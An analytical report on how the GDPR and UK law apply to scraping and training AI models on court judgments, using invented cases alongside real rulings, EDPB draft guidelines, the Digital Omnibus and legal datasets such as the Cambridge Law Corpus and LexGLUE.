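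The purpose limitation rule also requires a controller to collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one. "Helping lawyers draft submissions in criminal cases" is specific enough, while "developing AI products" probably is not. If nobody has chosen a general-purpose model's uses yet, the EDPB recommends that developers at least state the kind of objective they are pursuing, such as commercial or scientific.

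It is less clear whether Fennick's purpose must also be compatible with the court's. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Some lawyers think this test binds only the controller that first collected the data, so Fennick would just need a legal basis of its own. Others reply that the rule would then be worthless, because anyone could escape it by passing data to another company. The draft guidelines restate the principle and refer readers to the 2024 Opinion, so they don't settle the dispute. Fennick could probably pass the test if it applies, because courts publish judgments partly so that lawyers can use them as precedents, but a tenant-screening company could not rely on that reason.

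### Legitimate interest in three steps

A controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Fennick cannot realistically get consent from everyone in 200,000 judgments, and the EDPB accepts that consent will rarely work for scraping. That leaves legitimate interest. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, describes a "reasonably robust assumption" among practitioners that they could use this basis for training. According to IAPP's summary for privacy professionals, *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the 2024 Opinion confirms that they generally can. But the Opinion does not approve training in general. A developer has to pass three tests, and failing any one of them makes the processing unlawful.

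The **legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, not speculative. The EDPB's 2024 examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users. A drafting assistant for defence lawyers is at least as good a reason, so Fennick meets this requirement.

**Necessity.** The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no equally effective way to achieve it that intrudes less. The EDPB suggests collecting less data, or using pseudonymised or synthetic data (artificial text made to resemble real text). Fennick's assistant has to learn how courts reason about self-defence, and Toller's name doesn't help with that. If a model trained on judgments with the names masked works as well, the names aren't necessary. Fennick could argue that lawyers in some countries cite leading cases by the parties' names, and that an assistant that couldn't recognise those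 names would be useless. That is a fair reason to keep the titles of a few thousand precedents, but a poor one to keep the name of every defendant, victim and witness.

**The balancing test.** Finally, Fennick must weigh its interest against those of the people in the judgments. The EDPB looks at the nature of the data, the scale and context of the collection, the likely consequences, and what people could reasonably expect. The more sensitive the data, the more they weigh against the company. The EDPB adds that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques, so a mistake at this stage may be hard to undo.

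Toller's expectations probably count against Fennick as well. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect reuse of information they made visible to everyone themselves. Toller did not publish his conviction. He might have expected reporters and lawyers to read it, but in 2015 he could hardly have expected a company to train a language model on it.

One of the draft's worked examples might falsely reassure developers of legal tools. It concludes that a text-generating system would generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible sources, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. But the example also assumes that the people concerned manifestly made the content public themselves, which most people named in judgments did not do. In an opposite example, a company that collects voice recordings without any safeguards fails the test. None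 of the examples involves a court, and scraped judgments fall somewhere between these two.

When the balance goes against a company, it can add extra safeguards to try to change the result. The EDPB's suggestions include an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins, early deletion of unneeded data, and removing duplicate texts, which lowers the risk of memorisation. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards, so if data minimisation requires Fennick to remove names, removing them doesn't improve its position in the balance. The draft doesn't separate the two clearly, since it lists pseudonymisation both as a required measure and as an extra safeguard.

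### Health data and the "made public" exception

Toller's psychiatric report is special category data. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

Scrapers tend to rely on the exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that this applies only if the person intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information accessible to the general public. Litigants rarely do that. A doctor wrote Toller's report for the trial, the judge quoted it, and the court put it online. Even a claimant who volunteers medical evidence does so to prove an injury, and accepts publicity because the court hears cases in public. The exception might cover a diagnosis that someone later discusses on television, but it would not cover other details in the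 same judgment that the person never mentioned.

Another exception covers processing that is necessary for legal claims, such as when a lawyer needs an earlier judgment for a client's appeal. Fennick could argue that its assistant will help with thousands of such appeals, but it is hard to show that training a product is "necessary" for claims that do not yet exist.

A third argument comes from *GC and Others* (C-136/17), which the Court of Justice decided in September 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One man's links led to reports of his conviction for sexually assaulting children, and another's to old articles about an investigation into party funding that had since ended without a trial for him. If the ban on processing sensitive data applied to Google in the ordinary way, Google would have had to check every page before listing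 it, and no search engine could operate.

The Court held that the prohibition applied to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, it takes effect when a person asks Google to remove a link. Google must then decide whether keeping the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. For reports of criminal proceedings, it must consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed, the outcome and the person's role in public life. Even if the link stays, Google must list results showing the current legal position first. Someone searching for Toller should therefore see the acquittal before the conviction.

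### The Cologne ruling

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne extended this reasoning to AI training. It refused a consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users.

After a summary review, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. They gave weight to several facts: search engines could already find the posts, Meta had announced its plans, it removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. On sensitive data, they held that users with public profiles had made their own details public. For other people mentioned in those posts, they followed *GC and Others* and held that the ban on processing sensitive data applied only once a person asked Meta to remove the information.

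Critics object most to that last step. They argue that a search engine helps people find pages that others have written, whereas Meta was choosing material for its own product, and that people who had never opened an account were unlikely to know they had anything to object to. They also cite the 2023 Facebook case, in which the Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole dataset collected in bulk if it contains even one sensitive item that the company cannot separate from the rest. The Cologne ruling is a useful precedent for developers, but a fragile one, because the judges decided in urgent proceedings without asking the Court of Justice for its view, and the losing side could not appeal.

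The Cologne ruling would help Fennick less than it helped Meta, because most of the facts that persuaded the judges are missing from Fennick's case. Toller has no account with the court's website, got no notice of the scraping and cannot set his judgment to private.

### Incidental collection under the draft guidelines

The EDPB now partly agrees with the Cologne court. In the draft guidelines, it accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant when a scraper picks up special category data incidentally, meaning that the controller did not intend to collect them and took steps to avoid it. The EDPB sets four conditions:

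- the processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways;
- any special category data are incidental and residual, with no intentional processing;
- the controller cannot tell, or can hardly tell, whether and how far such data are present, and so cannot prevent their collection;
- the controller does what is within its power to keep the data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, the developer must define precise criteria and filter out sensitive data before collecting anything. If it collects sensitive data anyway, it must delete the data as soon as it finds it or when a person makes a plausible request. During development, it must test whether outsiders can extract sensitive data from the model. Once the product is in use, it must monitor the answers and block any that reveal such data.

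A company that scrapes millions of general websites and picks up a few judgments by chance might meet these conditions. Fennick almost certainly doesn't, because it chose criminal judgments deliberately, and anyone who knows criminal courts expects such judgments to discuss mental illness, addiction and sexual violence. Fennick could delete the medical passages before training, but then the assistant would learn little about the diminished responsibility of mentally ill defendants, which defence lawyers would want to ask it about.

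### Article 10 and criminal convictions

For Fennick, the most serious obstacle is Article 10, which governs data on criminal convictions, offences and related security measures. It allows processing only if an official authority controls it, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards. Article 6 also applies, so a private company needs both a legitimate interest and a law that permits the processing. Article 10 itself contains no exception for consent or for information that is already public. Its last sentence reserves any "comprehensive register of criminal convictions" for official authority.

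Copying from a court's website does not satisfy the first alternative, because the court has no control over what happens on Fennick's computers. Fennick therefore needs a law that authorises its processing.

Article 10 also covers data about defendants who were acquitted. In *GC and Others* the Court held that information about an investigation or trial relates to "offences" even if no conviction followed, so Article 10 still protects Toller, who was acquitted.

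Two years later the Court took an even broader view of "offences" in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19). Latvian law let anyone obtain a driver's penalty points for traffic offences without giving a reason, and the road safety authority also passed the data to companies for reuse. Latvia classed these offences as administrative. The Court ruled that Article 10 could still apply, because "offence" has a single meaning across the EU. It considered the classification in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, and concluded that penalty points were covered.

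An official body controlled the Latvian register, so the system met the first alternative in Article 10, but the Court still rejected it. The Court accepted that road safety was an important aim but found that Latvia could pursue it by less intrusive means, and stressed that publicity could stigmatise drivers. Neither the public's right to see official documents nor the companies' interest in reuse justified open access. In 2024 the Court ruled similarly against a television producer who had asked a Finnish court for a person's criminal record.

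These rulings concerned records about individuals, whereas a judgment also explains how a court used its power. The Court of Justice has not decided whether open justice can justify putting named criminal judgments online for everyone. Even so, its reasoning in these rulings makes it difficult for Fennick to claim that publication alone authorises reuse. The company also cannot rely on EU rules that encourage the reuse of public-sector information, because they do not change data protection law.

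Everything then depends on national law, which varies widely.

| Country | What national law permits outside official control | What this means for Fennick |
|---|---|---|
| France | People who reuse published judgments may process offence data, provided that the processing has neither the aim nor the effect of re-identifying anyone. | The clearest permission, but it assumes judgments from which the courts have masked the names |
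| Italy | A statute, regulation or ministerial decree must authorise the processing. The privacy code separately allows people to disseminate full judgments, with exceptions. | Fennick could argue that the second rule covers it, but training is not obviously dissemination |
| Netherlands | The law lists exceptions, including explicit consent, legal claims and data that the person manifestly made public. | No exception clearly fits |
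| Spain | Apart from processing that another law covers, lawyers may record information that their clients give them. | Almost certainly closed |
| United Kingdom | The Data Protection Act 2018 lists conditions, including legal proceedings, legal advice and data that the person manifestly made public. | Fennick could try the conditions for legal work, but they suit a particular matter better than training |

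It is also unclear under the GDPR which national law governs a company working in several of these countries. If the company copied French judgments to a server in Madrid, for example, there could be a serious dispute over whether the French permission still applied.

Lawyers also disagree about the scope of Article 10. Some would call a complete, searchable collection of a country's criminal judgments a comprehensive register, which no private company may keep. Fennick could reply that a training collection is not an index of people, although its stored copy would become one once somebody added a search box. It is also unclear whether Article 10 protects victims and witnesses. The UK statute refers to offences by the data subject, which suggests that it does not, but the wording of Article 10 itself is wide enough to include them. If it does not protect them, the passenger whom Toller allegedly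 assaulted has less protection on this point than Toller does.

In *GC and Others*, the Court applied its flexible approach to offence data as well as special category data, so a developer could argue that incidental collection of either should be excused. But the EDPB's four conditions mention only special category data, and the Board warns against reading the ruling as a general exemption from either article. The argument would not help Fennick, which collects offence data on purpose.

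Fennick needs authorisation before it downloads the judgments, even if it masks the names afterwards, because copying and storing named judgments is already processing. It would be in a much stronger position if the court, or another body with authority to hold the data, removed the names first. How far that would help depends on whether the remaining details still identify people.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any large-scale processing of Article 10 data, and processing 200,000 criminal judgments is clearly large-scale. Fennick must therefore describe the risks and its safeguards in writing, and consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains.

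### Informing people who may be impossible to find

When a controller obtains personal data from someone other than the person it concerns, Article 14 requires the controller to inform that person, normally within a month. The notice must state who holds the data, why, on what legal basis and where it came from. The controller need not notify people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

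The EDPB says in the draft that companies doing no archiving, scientific or statistical work should not rely on this exception routinely. They must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In one of the draft's examples, a developer that collects 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice instead of informing people individually. In another, a developer that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

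Fennick's situation has elements of both. It has people's full names, but judgments seldom include an email address, and many of the addresses in them will be out of date. Tracing Toller would mean gathering more information about him, which would work against the aim of protecting his privacy. The exception probably applies to defendants, victims and most witnesses. The argument for applying it to lawyers and expert witnesses is much weaker, because their professional contact details are easy to find and they may appear in hundreds of the judgments.

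Regulators have not always accepted a notice on a website. In 2019 the Polish authority fined a company that had taken data on millions of business owners from public registers and emailed a notice only to those whose addresses it had. Of the roughly 90,000 people it emailed, more than 12,000 objected, which suggests that people are more likely to use their rights when they are notified individually. A Warsaw court later upheld the core of the decision but not the amount of the fine.

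If Fennick relies on the exception, it must still publish the information. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of the websites and pages, with the dates of collection. But a public, searchable list of case titles would let anyone check whether Toller had been on trial, so docket numbers would be safer.

### Choosing sources and removing names

Data minimisation limits a controller to personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary. The EDPB confirms that developers may still train on large volumes of data, but they must decide what they need before scraping. They should set precise criteria, map what the sources contain and filter out unneeded categories. During and after collection, they should remove items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. They should anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible.

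The draft goes further for some sources, recommending that developers exclude types of website that "structurally contain" data about vulnerable people or certain sensitive matters, such as financial or location information. Its examples are sites used mainly by minors. The EDPB does not mention court websites, but a database of criminal judgments contains sensitive data by its nature. A strict regulator could read the recommendation as telling Fennick not to collect it. A more lenient one could answer that the advice is for developers who want text of any kind, and that a legal assistant cannot learn criminal law from unrelated text. The lenient reading seems more sensible, but it justifies collecting only what the assistant needs, which strengthens the case for removing names.

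The EDPB also tells developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. A site can show its opposition with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated programs should not visit, or with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop such programs. If the court's website uses either against scrapers, Fennick should not scrape it. If the site uses neither, that helps Fennick little, because the EDPB says the absence of robots.txt does not amount to consent.

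The Board also treats these barriers as evidence of what people expect, since people who know that a website blocks scrapers have less reason to expect scraping. This reasoning makes some sense for a social network, whose members choose where to post, but much less for a court, because a defendant neither chooses the website nor checks its settings.

### Accuracy after an appeal

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for its purpose and, where necessary, up to date. The EDPB recommends using official and well-maintained sources, recording the date of scraping, and checking random samples. A court's own website is an excellent source by this standard, but its contents are among the most sensitive online. Following the advice on accuracy is therefore not enough for Fennick to satisfy the GDPR's other principles.

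The 2015 judgment is an accurate record of what the trial judge decided. If the assistant uses it only to learn how judges discuss self-defence, the later acquittal may not make the judgment inaccurate for that purpose, though a lawyer would want to know that the reasoning had failed on appeal. If the assistant can answer questions about Toller, the judgment becomes misleading. The EDPB says in the draft that developers must consider the model's output as well as its training data, and that any output containing personal data must also comply with the accuracy principle.

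Fennick should therefore match trial judgments with appeals before training, and either exclude or label those that were overturned. It must also decide what to do when an appeal succeeds a month after training ends. Google can reorder its search results when someone complains, but Fennick may have to block answers about Toller until it trains a new model. The EDPB leaves whether the existing model holds personal data to be decided case by case.

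### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Three of the changes would matter for judgments. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that companies could rely on legitimate interest to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions. Pseudonymised data would no longer be personal data for a company without the means to re-identify people. Article 9 would also gain an exception for special category data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out.

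Member states initially opposed the new Article 88c, on legitimate interest, in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a compromise text of 21 May deleted both that article and the new definition of personal data. The exception for leftover sensitive data survived, which the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed in September.

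By October the member states had changed their minds about legitimate interest. The Council of the EU announced their common position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, permits some use of sensitive data in training with new safeguards, and clarifies the legal ground for AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, though the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

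How much the new article would change is in dispute. noyb's *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group, calls it "digital expropriation", arguing that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights without any need to prove it. The group also points out that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply under other articles. The Commission's version had offered an unconditional right to object, while the existing right usually requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation. However, the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training, so for a careful developer the change may mainly reduce uncertainty. It would matter most where a company would otherwise fail the balancing test, which could well happen with scraped judgments.

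None of this was law at the end of 2026. Rudl expected Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, later reported on 7 December that talks within Parliament had paused because its largest political group was divided.

Even if the Council's text passed unchanged, it would help Fennick less than it would help a company scraping civil judgments. A developer that collected only judgments in contract disputes could rely on the new wording for names, and perhaps on the new exception for a stray medical detail. Fennick would still need a law that authorises it to process data about criminal convictions, and the Commission did not propose to change Article 10.

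## The rules for research, with the Cambridge Law Corpus as an example

The GDPR is less strict for a university that studies the same judgments as Fennick Legal. It relaxes several duties for scientific research, provided that the researchers protect the people in their data by other means.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) are the fullest account of these rules but, like the scraping guidelines, are a draft. The EDPB (2026) invited comments until 25 June, and no final version had appeared by early December.

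### What becomes easier

In this example, the invented university team that collected several thousand injury judgments, including Nora Halvick's, is based in the EU. It wants to know whether judges disbelieve women with back pain more often than men with back pain.

Lawyers disagree about whether Fennick's purpose must be compatible with the court's. The university can ignore that dispute, because Article 5(1)(b) presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected. According to the EDPB, neither the body that hands over the data nor the one that receives them has to run the compatibility test. The presumption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes, so the team would have to run the test if it later wanted to sell its dataset to a tenant-screening company.

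The team may also keep the judgments after its first study ends, so that others can check the results or the team can do related work. It has to name at least an area of research, such as how civil courts treat medical evidence, because "future research" is too vague.

Article 14 expressly mentions research as a case where informing people individually may take disproportionate effort. The EDPB gives three signs of disproportionate effort: a very large number of people, contact details that nobody can reasonably find, and data more than about ten years old. Researchers also don't have to inform people if doing so would ruin the study. In the draft's example, a team examines reports that teachers and police officers made about suspected child abuse, and the suspected parents would all object if they knew. Researchers who don't write to people should still publish a notice, on a website or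 through associations that represent those people. For injury claimants, the association might be a trade union.

The right to erasure does not apply if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which is hard to show. Removing Halvick from several thousand cases would hardly change the result, so the team should normally agree to do it. A refusal is easier to defend when the sample is small or when the names are part of what the researchers are studying. For example, the EDPB would let an institute studying the history of a piece of open-source software keep a programmer's former first name in the record of who wrote what.

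A research team may also refuse an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this to private bodies whose interests coincide with the public interest. The team must still consider the individual's reasons. Tom Ardley, the witness in Halvick's case, could say that former colleagues would recognise him from the account of his drinking even if his name were removed. National law may further limit some of these rights, including the right to see one's data.

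### What researchers still need

None of this provides a legal basis. A private institute can rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB accepts that genuine research often carries significant weight in the balancing test. Public authorities can't use that basis for their own tasks, so a state university normally relies on a law that gives it the task of doing research.

Information about Ardley's treatment is special category data, so the team again needs separate authority to use it. Explicit consent is as unrealistic as it was for Fennick, and Ardley did not make the information public himself. That leaves Article 9(2)(j), which permits research on such data if EU or national law provides for it and sets specific safeguards. The EDPB lists laws meant to do this in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and Italy, among others, but says it has not reviewed them.

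Article 10, on criminal convictions and offences, contains no exception for research. The draft's main text only restates the general rule, so researchers, like Fennick, usually depend on national law. Some countries have a law that authorises such research. For example, section 10 of the Danish data protection act covers both special category and criminal-offence data in studies of significant importance to society. In a country without such a law, a university could have no right to download criminal judgments that name people, even for an excellent study of sentencing that its ethics committee has approved.

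### Which projects count as research

The GDPR doesn't define scientific research. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says the term should be read broadly, to include privately funded work and "technological development and demonstration". The EDPB adds that the term may not be stretched beyond its common meaning, and proposes six factors for judging whether a project qualifies. A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research, while the people running any other project have to explain why it should count.

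A project can make money and still count as research. In one of the draft's examples, a start-up and a university faculty study bias in generative AI with a foundation's grant, an ethics review and a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even if the start-up later uses the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not count, because the retailer shares nothing and adds only to its own knowledge.

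The table applies the factors to three invented projects: the university's injury dataset, a benchmark that Fennick publishes to test how well different models read judgments, and Fennick's drafting assistant for defence lawyers.

| Factor | University dataset | Company's benchmark | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Yes: a research plan and a hypothesis | Yes, if Fennick explains how it chose cases and scored answers | Partly: engineers run careful tests, but to improve a product |
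| Ethical standards | Yes, with a committee's approval | Only if Fennick arranges a review | Doubtful |
| Verifiable, open results | Yes: other scholars can criticise the paper | Yes: anyone can rerun the test | No, if data and methods stay secret |
| Autonomy of qualified researchers | Yes | Only if they may publish a bad score for Fennick's own product | No: managers set the aims |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes | Yes, even if it also advertises Fennick | Weak: the main aim is sales |
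| Potential for new knowledge | Yes | Yes, if it tests something new | Possible |

The university's study passes easily, but putting the dataset online for everyone needs its own assessment. The EDPB judges a research database by who may use it and for what purpose. Its model case is an education agency that lets approved researchers work on pupils' records inside a secure system and take away only aggregate figures. A file that anyone can download for any purpose has none of these restrictions.

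The benchmark might or might not count as research. If Fennick used the same 2,000 questions privately to decide which version of its assistant to sell, its work would look much more like the retailer's.

Fennick's best argument that the assistant counts as research is the recital's reference to technological development. That argument might succeed for part of the work, such as an experiment on a new training method that the engineers design with a university and publish, but it would not make the product itself research. Fennick would still have to apply the ordinary tests and the EDPB's scraping guidelines to the product. The research draft draws a similar line in an example about a hospital consortium, where the pharmaceutical company in the group later develops a drug by itself and is solely responsible for that processing.

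EU legislators may change this boundary through the Digital Omnibus, which would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes widely differing proposals. The Commission's definition includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. Some members of the European Parliament want to add that developing, training and testing AI can be research, while others want to explicitly exclude it. The two members in charge of the file have tabled opposing definitions, one modelled on the OECD's definition of research and development and the other limited to autonomous work in the public interest. Wyber speaks for universities and libraries that want wide research freedoms, and prefers a clear definition to none. The *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* from Science Europe, an association of research organisations,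 was published on 27 November 2026 and still asked for changes before the negotiations began.

### Safeguards and names

Article 89 requires safeguards in exchange for the lighter duties. Researchers must use anonymised data if they can reach their goal that way. If they can't, they should pseudonymise the data. In the EDPB's reading, they may use data that directly identify people only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate.

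The back-pain study needs the claimant's sex, the injury, the judge's assessment of the evidence and a code for each judge. It doesn't need the name "Halvick", though a history of a famous trial would need the names.

The draft also lists measures for the risks that remain after names are removed. Researchers can work inside a secure system without keeping local copies, sign contracts that forbid re-identification, submit to an ethics board, or give everyone an unconditional right to object.

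### The Cambridge Law Corpus

*The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection that can serve as an example for these rules. It holds 258,146 cases from 53 UK courts and tribunals, the oldest from the sixteenth century, and keeps the names of the people in them. A legal technology company, CourtCorrect, supplied the files. The project falls under UK law, so the EDPB's draft doesn't bind it, but the main provisions are similar enough to compare.

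About a quarter of the cases, 65,034, are unreported immigration and asylum decisions. Another 36,772 come from employment tribunals and 18,445 from a tribunal for disputes between leaseholders and landlords. The courts often withhold names in asylum claims, but many others in the corpus are workers and residents whom an employer or landlord might well want to look up.

Östling and colleagues claim several exemptions. They did not inform the people in the cases, because that would be practically impossible and disproportionate. They also argue that research in the public interest has privileges for reusing data and for handling sensitive data. In return they set conditions:

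- Applicants must work at a university or other research institution, and their dean or an equivalent authority must confirm that the research has ethical clearance.
- They must promise not to do research that identifies people, companies or similar entities.
- They must comply with UK data protection law and with the law where they work.
- Anyone may ask the team to remove a case or a detail. The team undertakes to do so immediately, and users must delete it too.

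This is far more than most builders of legal datasets have done. The argument about notification is sound, given the number and age of the cases. The promise of removal goes further than the law requires, since the team could legally refuse some requests. However, it helps only people who find out that the corpus exists.

The claim that processing is unlikely to cause substantial damage is less well supported. Östling and colleagues base it partly on all the cases being public in other repositories. Yet their appendix cites a study of 5,408 administrative court judgments that a subscription service had found, and only 55 per cent of them were on the free website BAILII. "Public" evidently includes judgments that only paying lawyers can read, though this doesn't prove the corpus contains anything hard to find. The researchers also reason that parties should expect to see their names in judgments,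 but this argument barely addresses reuse and doesn't cover witnesses.

The two experiments in the paper extract case outcomes and trace how areas of law rise and fall over time. Neither seems to need litigants' names, and the printed examples replace names with a placeholder. The ban on identifying people makes it even harder to justify keeping names in the corpus, since researchers who obey it have few uses for them. The ban also covers companies, so nobody may use the corpus to find out which landlord loses most often, though that kind of research is one of the better reasons to keep names.

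The best defence of keeping names in the corpus is that masking software would miss some of them and damage some citations. British judgments have no standard layout, lawyers cite precedents by the parties' names, and scanning has introduced errors in about 3 per cent of the words on a sample of scanned pages. Östling and colleagues remark that a team in South Korea could release its corpus more simply because the courts there anonymise judgments as they write them. The difficulty of masking explains why a first release kept the names, but some users may not need them. The team could offer a masked version by default and the full text to those who give a reason.

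### Criminal cases in the corpus

The corpus includes 5,787 decisions from the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal. Östling and colleagues never cite Article 10 in their legal discussion. For sensitive data, they cite Article 6 and some recitals, though the rules on such data are in Article 9.

The paper could have cited the research condition in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers both special category and criminal-offence data. The processing must be necessary for the research, follow the Article 89 safeguards and be in the public interest. A university corpus with ethical approval has a good chance of meeting the condition, so the omission probably doesn't make the corpus unlawful.

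A general argument from open justice obscures the hardest question because it doesn't address whether research on criminal appeals needs the defendants' names.

One provision that Östling and colleagues do cite is an exemption for academic publishing. It can override all of Article 10, but only to the extent that complying would be incompatible with publishing academic work. The exemption fits an article that discusses a conviction better than it fits the distribution of a quarter of a million cases.

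The British condition also does not apply outside Britain. A researcher in Madrid who downloads the criminal appeals needs authority under Spanish law. The requirement to obey local law does not supply that authority, so the researcher must find it.

### When a researcher releases a model

Access limits work as long as the text stays with people who have accepted them. Östling and colleagues suggest that the corpus could be used to fine-tune language models, which means training them further on specialised text, and potentially to train them from scratch. Many researchers publish the models they train.

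Suppose a doctoral student in Leeds properly obtains the corpus, fine-tunes a text-generating model on it and puts the model online. A landlord who downloads the model has made no promises to Cambridge, has no dean or ethical clearance, and can ask it about anyone. If a claimant later has her case removed from the corpus, the student must delete the file, but the model does not change. Whether it would reveal anything about her depends on how much it memorised. A model that only labels sentences as "outcome" or "not outcome" poses a much smaller privacy risk.

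None of the safeguards listed in the paper covers trained models. The student's promise not to do research that identifies people doesn't clearly rule out publishing the model, because the student isn't trying to identify anyone. The corpus team could address this by requiring users to mask names before training a generative model, to test whether outsiders can extract personal details from it, or to share it only with people who accept the same terms. The last option would protect people best, but researchers would dislike it most because others could no longer freely check their results.

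The text can also leave the university during ordinary research. Östling and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving them the full text of cases, which meant sending it to a company's computers. The printed examples suggest that the names may have been masked by then, but terms of access should still cover outside services.

### The UK rules since 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British provisions, and most of its data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Scientific research now means any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not. This definition is looser than the EDPB's six factors. Fennick's benchmark would very probably qualify under it. The company would also have a better argument that its model qualifies, although technological development counts only so far as it can reasonably be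 described as scientific.

The safeguards remain, in new articles of the UK GDPR. Researchers must still work without identifying people where they can. They may not process data in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or use it to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. The Act also lists factors in whether informing people is disproportionate, including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. All three favour the Cambridge team. Another new exception helps bodies that collected data directly from people and later want to use that data for research, such as a law firm with its own case files.

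Little has changed for the criminal appeals in the corpus. A company that meets the wider definition must still satisfy the Schedule 1 condition, and would have to show that training its model on defendants' names is necessary and in the public interest.

### LexGLUE and the problem of obtaining judgments

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, is a benchmark that anyone can download. It combines seven English-language datasets, including about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and 7,800 from the US Supreme Court.

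In a brief ethics statement, Chalkidis and colleagues describe the data as "in the public sphere from a privacy perspective". They acknowledge that the matter is sensitive, and say that implied consent or legitimate interest could justify processing the court cases. They say they cannot currently imagine a harmful use of the benchmark, and cite the defence of legal NLP that Aletras, a member of their team, wrote with Tsarapatsanis.

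The GDPR has no separate category for data in the public sphere. It requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act, so applying to a court does not imply consent to being included in a benchmark. Legitimate interest is a better argument, at least for a private institution, but it does not satisfy Articles 9 and 10, which restrict the use of sensitive data, such as health data, and data about criminal convictions. Human rights cases often describe illness, imprisonment and ill-treatment by the police. If the lead author's university in Copenhagen relied on the Danish research provision, the data could later be used only for research or statistics, and nobody can guarantee that for an open download.

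The added risk may be small, as with the Chinese prison-term dataset, because the court in Strasbourg already publishes these cases in a free searchable database.

Other researchers struggle to get judgments at all, because the GDPR allows courts to share them for research but doesn't require it. Researchers on the Slovenian part of CREA2, a European project on algorithms that help people settle disputes, had difficulty obtaining court decisions. Chalkidis and colleagues blame such problems on bureaucratic inertia, outdated technology and worries about data protection. They accepted only publicly available datasets for LexGLUE, so it includes people who took cases to the European Court of Human Rights but not people who sued in Slovenian courts.

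## How courts and regulators have ruled on republished judgments

Few courts have ruled on AI systems that learn from judgments or search them for a person's name. The closest rulings concern companies and individuals who copied public judgments and republished them online. In each case, a court or regulator had to decide whether a person named in a published judgment can still object to how others use their name, which developers of legal AI tools also need to know.

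### Canada: a website that charged for removal

In the Federal Court of Canada case *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), a man had found his labour relations case on Globe24h.com, a website whose owner ran it from Romania and wanted a fee to remove the case. Globe24h had been copying Canadian court and tribunal decisions since July 2013. Anyone could already read them for free on CanLII, a database funded by Canada's law societies, but the court noted that Globe24h let search engines such as Google index its copies and CanLII did not. As a result, an employer searching Google for an applicant's name could come across a decision by accident, while only people looking for court decisions would find it on CanLII.

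PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, normally requires a company to get consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information. The law makes an exception for "publicly available" information, but under the Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2001), information in an open court record qualifies only if the company's use of it "relate[s] directly to the purpose for which the information appears" there. Whether or not people consent, the company's purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

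Justice Mosley ruled against the site on every point. PIPEDA applied despite the Romanian address, because the site copied Canadian decisions and the harm fell on people in Canada. The owner said he was making the law freely accessible, but CanLII and similar sites already did that. Mosley agreed with the Privacy Commissioner that the owner's real purpose was to make money by getting people to pay for removal (Federal Court of Canada, 2017). Courts name people so that the public can check how judges decide cases, and a business that makes litigants pay to escape the publicity could discourage people from going to court. The site's use of the names therefore did not relate directly to the reason they were in the decisions.

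The site did not qualify as journalism either. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that the judge found no evidence that the owner meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, and that the exemption covers only information that an organisation uses solely for journalism.

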